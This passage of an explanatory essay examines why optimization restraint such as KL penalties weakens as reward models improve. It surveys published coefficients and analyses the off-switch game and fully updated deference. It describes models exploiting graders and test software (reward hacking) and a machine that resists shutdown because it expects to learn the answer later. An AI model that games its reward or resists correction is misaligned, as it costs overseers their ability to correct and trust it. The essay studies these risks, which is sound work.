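1. Engineers set restraint at the level that performs best in their tests.
2. More data reduce estimation error, so the best-performing level of restraint falls.
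3. Misspecification bias stays, however much data the engineers collect.

If all three hold, engineers will optimize their systems harder and harder against a proxy that is still wrong.

### Do the premises hold?

Developers often choose the amount of restraint by testing. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI tried a range of weights on the KL penalty, called KL coefficients (τ in the earlier formulas). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor results with coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02. But many developers copy a coefficient from an earlier recipe. *expo* (2026), which proposes adjusting the penalty during training, notes that most methods built on one popular algorithm keep its fixed coefficient. A copied coefficient doesn't fall as data grow unless someone tunes it again.

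In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence that a better proxy calls for a smaller coefficient. They optimized a 13-billion-parameter policy against two reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank. With the 70-billion-parameter one, the best coefficient was lower and the best performance was higher. They settled on coefficients of 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

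Both reward models were trained on the same dataset, so this comparison concerns model size, not data. Ivison and colleagues also did not rescale the reward models' scores. If the larger model's scores varied less, just keeping restraint the same would have required a smaller coefficient, though the researchers report that their training worked well despite differences in scale.

In the same experiment, the amount of restraint that looked best depended on the test. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest coefficient shown, but accuracy on primary-school mathematics problems fell considerably there. An engineer who tuned on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen the least restraint available, whereas Ivison and colleagues used a broad set of tests and kept more restraint.

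The premise that the best amount of restraint falls as data grows has exceptions, such as the earlier example in which noise had hidden a misjudged style of response. The premise that the bias persists is true for label error but not for capacity error, which larger models reduce.

### Does harder optimization mean less safety?

If more data raise the true reward at every level of restraint, a designer who could measure the true reward would never end up worse off with more data, because keeping the old level of restraint would already give a better result. This designer would relax restraint only to the floor, while one who tunes on held-out labels from the same source would relax it further.

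Even the well-informed designer may accept more harm in absolute terms. In the earlier extension of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, the true reward at distance d is d(α − (β + γ)d), where γd² is the harm from exploiting label error. The best distance is α/(2(β + γ)), where the harm is γα²/(4(β + γ)²). The table uses the same invented values as before, α = 1 and γ = 0.1.

| β | Highest possible true reward | Harm from label error at that point |
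|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The true reward already has the harm subtracted from it. As the reward model improves, the net benefit grows fivefold and the harm grows 25-fold. This is worthwhile if the same people receive the benefit and bear the harm. But if safety means keeping the harm below a fixed limit, or if the harm falls on other people, then safety wears away even though the designer has made no mistake.

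### KL coefficients from 2022 to 2026

Developers often publish their KL coefficients, which readers can use to check whether restraint is falling in practice. OpenAI trained all of InstructGPT's policies, which had up to 175 billion parameters, with the same coefficient and against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models could predict held-out comparisons better, but their training was less stable and they needed far more computation.

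In *Llama 2* (2023), by contrast, Meta halved the penalty coefficient for the two largest models. It kept a penalty because it stabilized training and reduced reward hacking, but those reasons don't explain why the coefficient should be smaller for larger models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mostly with rules that check final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Its penalty coefficient was a twentieth of InstructGPT's. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy, from which the penalty measures divergence, with the latest policy. DeepSeek explains that a policy can move far from its start over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration against stability. R1-Zero, the first model in the series, trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty applied separately to 26 successive stretches of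 training and never to the total distance from the starting policy.

Some later recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting policy anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty is meant for reward models trained on the starting policy's responses. A rule that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the responses change. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation used by the reference policy during training, and may improve performance.

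*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength differs between domains, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason with tools, sets the penalty coefficient to zero.

| Recipe | Year | Main source of reward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Reward model trained on human comparisons | 0.02 |
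| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 2023 | Reward models trained on human comparisons | 0.01 |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion parameters | 2023 | Reward models trained on human comparisons | 0.005 |
| Ivison and colleagues, smaller reward model | 2024 | Reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences | 0.05 |
| Ivison and colleagues, larger reward model | 2024 | Reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences | 0.0325 |
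| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | Mostly rules that check answers | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | Rules that check answers | None |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 2025 | Rules that check answers | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | Depends on the task | Varies, with little or none for mathematics |
| *DeepTool* | 2026 | Feedback on the reasoning process | 0 |

The coefficients get smaller over time, but none of these developers cites a larger set of comparisons as a reason. The main change is in the source of the reward. Among recipes that use a learned reward model, the highest coefficients come from 2024, not 2022.

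### Why the coefficients are hard to compare

The best policy depends only on the ratio of the coefficient to the scale of the reward, so the coefficient means little on its own. DeepSeek-R1 and many later recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. This has the same effect as multiplying the coefficient by that standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 of 16 responses are right and 0.24 when 15 are. The same coefficient restrains the policy about half as strongly on a question it nearly always gets right as on one it gets right half the time.

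Recipes also differ in what they penalize. Many add x − log x − 1 to the loss for each token, where x is the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the current policy's. When the responses come from the current policy, the average of this quantity is the usual KL divergence, but the average gradient, which training follows, is the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence of the reference policy from the current one.

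The two divergences can differ greatly. In the earlier example, where an overrated response went from one in a million to half of all responses, the usual divergence is 6.2 nats. The reversed one is only 0.7, because it mainly measures how much rarer the reference policy's usual responses have become. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty at the same coefficient of 0.1, and those with a correct gradient always outperformed the one that only adds this quantity to the loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 also corrects the gradient.

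### What happens when developers remove the penalty?

In some tests, removing the penalty makes little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty changed a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics problems from 53.4% to 54.0%. *iGRPO* (2026) reports only small differences across penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.001, with the best result at 0.0001.

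In other tests, the penalty was necessary. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), in which DeepSeek trained a reward model by reinforcement learning, reports that performance collapsed on parts of some benchmarks, including one on chat, when the coefficient was too small.

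Even a tiny penalty for departing from the starting model can determine which of several equally rewarded policies is best. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the penalty's coefficient is zero, training can erase the model's other abilities because the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good without the penalty. With a very small positive coefficient, the best policy is close to the starting policy with its wrong answers removed.

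Training can also be restrained when the KL coefficient is zero. DeepTool still limits how much each update can change the policy, and stops after at most 1,000 steps. DeepSeek cut its KL coefficient but tightly limited how long the policy could optimize learned preference rewards, the least reliable part of its reward. In the second stage of training R1, it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason.

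Contrary to the trend, the method in *expo* strengthens the penalty as the policy's accuracy rises. The idea is that a failing policy needs room to explore, whereas a successful one has more to lose by changing. But the method measures accuracy with the training reward, so a policy that exploited an error in that reward would also count as accurate.

Rules that check answers also have errors. In the experiments on visual-spatial reasoning, some responses received the reward for correct format even though their reasoning section was empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses received it for additional empty sections. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes similar behaviour in larger training runs, where models exploit graders and test software instead of solving the task.

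The published coefficients therefore can't show that growing datasets are wearing restraint away, but they do show that developers don't treat the KL penalty as a permanent safeguard. Developers will drop it to save memory when their tests show no benefit from it.

### Does a machine's reason to accept correction fade too?

A similar argument applies to machines that accept correction because they are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U.

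If the person always chooses correctly, waiting gives U when U is positive and zero otherwise. The gain from waiting over the robot's next best choice is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average under the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks that U could have either sign. But it shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain.

The table shows the gain when the robot's belief about U is normal with a mean of 1. The last column assumes that the person makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, whatever the stakes. This is simpler than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake.

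| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting, faultless person | Gain from waiting, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.010 |

Going from the first row to the last takes about 64 times as many independent observations of what people want. Between those rows, acting without permission becomes the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. When a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, for example, the right action is already clear, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

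Deference in this game is restraint that comes from estimation error. Like the posterior means discussed earlier, the robot's estimate already includes caution. If the robot's beliefs are correct, losing deference does no harm, because the robot stops asking only when the answer is nearly certain.

### Fully updated deference

A problem arises when the robot's beliefs are wrong in a way that more evidence won't correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine that assumes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to switch it off, the machine learns that its current plan is wrong, and letting them decide may look better than guessing between the other two options.

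But the machine can also resist being switched off, find out which of the three best fits people's behaviour, and then pursue that one. It expects this to work better than being switched off, so its uncertainty gives it no lasting reason to accept correction. If it can foresee that it will learn the answer later, it has a reason to resist now.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. The two preferences are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake reverses a sign, so the machine counts the −50 as a gain of 54.

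The mistake does damage in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the expected result is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

Hard-coding the machine to obey raises the expected result to 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If this reward is large, the machine shuts down even when its reward function is correct. If it equals what the machine would otherwise have received, the machine's behavior depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or raises its total reward.

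A machine's model of people is likely to contain errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies how to infer goals from behaviour, describes the standard models of human behaviour as wrong in most applications. Such errors have the same effect as label error, because more behavioural data only makes the machine more confident in the wrong interpretation.

### Russell's replies

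Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", objects that the machine in the paperclip story is certain of something false, which he argues could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He adds that a small final error might not matter. If pursuing the machine's version of human values gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

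Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to settle on something far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the central question in the dispute is whether a machine could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and impossible to correct.

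More evidence can't separate quality from a shared offset, as in the example of the noisy readings, so a broad prior isn't enough. If the machine in that example correctly allows for an offset variance of 0.25, the standard deviation of its estimate of quality never falls below 0.45. With an estimated value of 1, the gain from waiting for a faultless person levels off at about 0.002. If the machine wrongly assumes no offset, the gain falls to zero.

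Deference can therefore have a floor, just as shrinkage does, if the machine correctly accounts for how its evidence could be wrong. The person at the switch must also judge quality without the raters' offset, or their decision gives the machine no new information. In this example the floor is too low to be useful in practice, because it would disappear if the person erred 1% of the time.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine of this kind shuts down when people need it to. Among other things, people must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the machine must have access to their observations. These conditions will sometimes fail in practice because operators press the button by mistake or notice something the machine didn't detect.

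Russell's 99.9% also assumes something hard to establish, because it describes the result after the machine has pursued its version of human values. A version that is 99.9% accurate in ordinary situations could still be badly wrong about the situations the machine would bring about, as in the examples of errors concentrated in a few responses.

### Restraint that doesn't depend on data

More data gives no reason to relax some forms of restraint. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a machine that ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by its proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top hundredth when q = 0.01.

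No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If harm is measured on a scale that never goes below zero, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million choices, a machine with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the proxy ranks every disaster at the top. Designers can choose q from the risk in the base distribution and the risk they will accept, neither of which depends on how many comparisons trained the proxy.

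The guarantee needs a base distribution that is already safe, and it covers only one choice. If a machine makes 100 choices and uses q = 0.9 for each, a particular sequence can become about 38,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Replacing the base distribution with the latest policy also weakens the guarantee. If each of R1-Zero's 26 stretches of training had at most doubled the probability of any response, a response could still have become 67 million times as likely by the end.

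Economists have studied a different kind of lasting caution. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed methods for decision-makers who fear that their model is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about all of them. In one version, the value of an action with outcome u is the lowest value, over the models m still under consideration, of

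−λ log E_m[e^(−u/λ)].

As data rule out models, doubt about which model is right fades. λ represents doubt about the whole set of models, with a smaller λ meaning more doubt, and it doesn't change automatically with more data. If only one model remains and u is normal under it, the formula reduces to the mean of u minus its variance divided by 2λ.

For example, suppose the data leave only one plausible model, in which a risky action has a mean value of 1.5 and a variance of 4. With λ = 2, the decision-maker values the action at 0.5 and so prefers a guaranteed value of 1. An ordinary decision-maker with the same model would take the risky action.

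This approach can't protect against an outcome that every available model rules out completely, which matters for Yudkowsky's example. It considers distortions of those models, but gives an infinite penalty to any distortion that gives some probability to an outcome that had none under the original model.

### Who would keep paying for it?

A designer who keeps q fixed gives up more true reward as the proxy improves. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal. If their correlation is 0.5, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 0.65 standard deviations of true reward. If more data raise the correlation to 0.9, the same change adds 1.16. At either correlation, it also raises the upper bound on the risk of disaster from 100 to 10,000 times the base level.

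Tuning would also remove this kind of restraint. If designers chose q and λ by testing on held-out labels with the same bias, they would pick a smaller q and a larger λ as data grew. To keep both fixed, they would have to accept lower scores on tests that appear increasingly reliable.

Developers sometimes accept lower scores. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language because people find the result more readable, even though its tests showed a slight loss of performance. Anyone who reads a response can see that benefit, but a quantilizer's benefit is harder to see because it lies in avoiding rare disasters. A test with a few thousand prompts would almost never reveal a failure that occurs once in a million responses.
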